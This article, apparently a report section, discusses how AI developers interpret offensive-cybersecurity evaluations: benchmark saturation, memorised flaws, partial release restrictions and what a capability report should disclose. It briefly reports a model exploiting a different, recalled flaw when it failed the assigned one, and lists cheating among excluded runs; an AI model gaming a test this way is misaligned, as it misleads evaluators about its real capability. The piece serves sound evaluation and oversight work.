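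Uncertainty, rather than a model's scores, can raise a risk rating. In its September card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low" instead of "very low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in security evaluations.

### Missed danger or needless restriction?

The best argument for acting before the evidence is complete is that a developer can lift a needless restriction later, but may not be able to undo the harm from a missed danger, because attackers can use a model as soon as it is available.

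Restrictions also disadvantage defenders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says firms must weigh how their models benefit defenders. In OpenAI's tests, for example, Astra wrote reports and patches for the flaws it found.

Developers can reduce this burden by restricting only part of what a model does. *Path to Astra* describes OpenAI's plan for a general release that limits the most advanced security work to a group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 after concluding that its safeguards had brought the remaining risk down to "moderate or lower". In both cases, the developer could not rule out a danger and used safeguards instead of withholding the model. Because partial restrictions are less disruptive than a ban, weaker evidence is enough to justify them. They also shift much of the uncertainty from the model's ability to the safeguards,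 which need their own tests.

A cautious rule is much less useful if it applies to every new model. OpenAI, Meta and Google have all reported in 2026 that they couldn't rule out that a model had reached some threshold. If developers say this about both a model that scores near zero on the hard tests and one that breaks into a browser by itself, the statement doesn't help governments or customers tell the two apart. A developer can prevent this by publishing its estimate of how likely the model is to be above the threshold, and its reasons.

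### When a model solves nearly everything

A test is *saturated* when the best models solve almost all of its tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100% on Anthropic's 35 Cybench tasks. If Opus succeeded in all of its 1,050 runs, its average failure rate on those tasks is almost certainly below 0.3%. Another thousand runs would make that figure more precise but would not show which model is stronger or how much more either could do. According to notes by hugobowne, in *Section 3*, Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about the most advanced models.

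Meta's results show that a saturated test can hide a large difference between models. GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark 1.1 look similar on Cybench, where they scored 100.0% and 92.9%. On ExploitGym, which requires a working attack on a real program, GPT-5.5 scored 14.8% and Muse Spark 0.8%. Epoch AI similarly explains that some people considered GPT-5.5 the equal of Mythos Preview because many of the early comparisons used nearly saturated tests. Newer tests showed a large gap in the two models' ability to develop attacks.

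When models failed most easy tasks, a developer could argue that they were not yet capable of harder attacks. Once a model saturates the easy tasks by solving them all, the developer can no longer argue this, although the result doesn't show that the model can carry out harder attacks. The developer then has to find harder tasks or treat those attacks as possible.

Trends also become unreliable when models exhaust the available tasks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports AISI's November 2025 estimate that the length of security tasks models can complete was doubling about every eight months. AISI later shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are well above both trend lines, but with very wide uncertainty because they had exhausted the tasks.

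OpenAI has retired two older tests, its own CTF challenges and CVE-Bench, because they were saturated. Replacing a test breaks the comparison with older models unless the developer also runs some of them on the new tasks. OpenAI did this with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on Sandbox Bench, a new set of 22 targets. Astra broke into ten targets and Sol into one. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.004 for this difference, so even a small set of tasks can reveal a large difference if the tasks are hard enough.

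New tests can also saturate quickly. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspects that Astra's training data included some of the flaws. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a version with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Noze reports that Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 11.5% on these newer flaws. The drop from 100% doesn't measure memorisation alone, because the original test gives credit for partial progress and the newer figures appear to count only complete attacks.

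Tasks can also be too hard to show a difference between models. Muse Spark 1.0 scored 0.0% on CyScenarioBench and version 1.1 scored 0.5%, although version 1.1 was clearly better on Cybench, at 92.9% compared with 65.4%. A useful set needs tasks at several levels of difficulty, including some that the best current model solves about half the time and some that it can't yet solve.

### The minimum a report should state

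A reader can interpret a security score only if the report gives:

- *The model:* the exact version, its reasoning effort, which safeguards were active and when the runs took place. Digital Watch gives GPT-5.5 two complete attacks in ten attempts on The Last Ones, while another count has three in ten. Without dates, readers can't tell whether these are separate sets of runs.
- *The tasks:* how many there were, where they came from, which ones the evaluator left out, and whether solutions were public.
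- *The runs:* how many per task, with the number of successes on each task.
- *The setup:* the scaffold, tools, internet access and information given to the agent.
- *The budget:* the limit on tokens, time or money, and how many runs reached it.
- *The score:* pass@1, pass@k or partial credit, and what counted as success.
- *Excluded and disputed runs:* how many ended in refusals, technical errors or cheating, and how the evaluator counted them.
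- *The uncertainty:* an interval, and whether it applies to these tasks or to tasks of this kind.
- *The elicitation:* how much work went into the setup, and whether the evaluator tuned it on the tasks that produced the score.
- *The decision:* the threshold, the rule for uncertain results, and what result would have changed the outcome.

Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the tasks themselves or the names of programs with unrepaired flaws. It is a poor reason to withhold the number of runs. Most of the list fits into a short paragraph, as in this invented example:

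> In September, the model (version 2.1, high reasoning effort, no safeguards) solved 52% of 40 unpublished CTF tasks on average, with five runs per task. The 95% interval is 47% to 57% for these tasks and 40% to 64% for tasks of this kind. Each run used a plain command-line scaffold without internet access and had a limit of 10 million tokens, which 18 of the 200 runs reached. The model refused in six runs, which we counted as failures. We found no cheating and excluded no runs. We spent 100 hours improving the setup on 30 other tasks. Our policy requires stronger safeguards if the upper end of the wider interval exceeds 60%, so we applied them.
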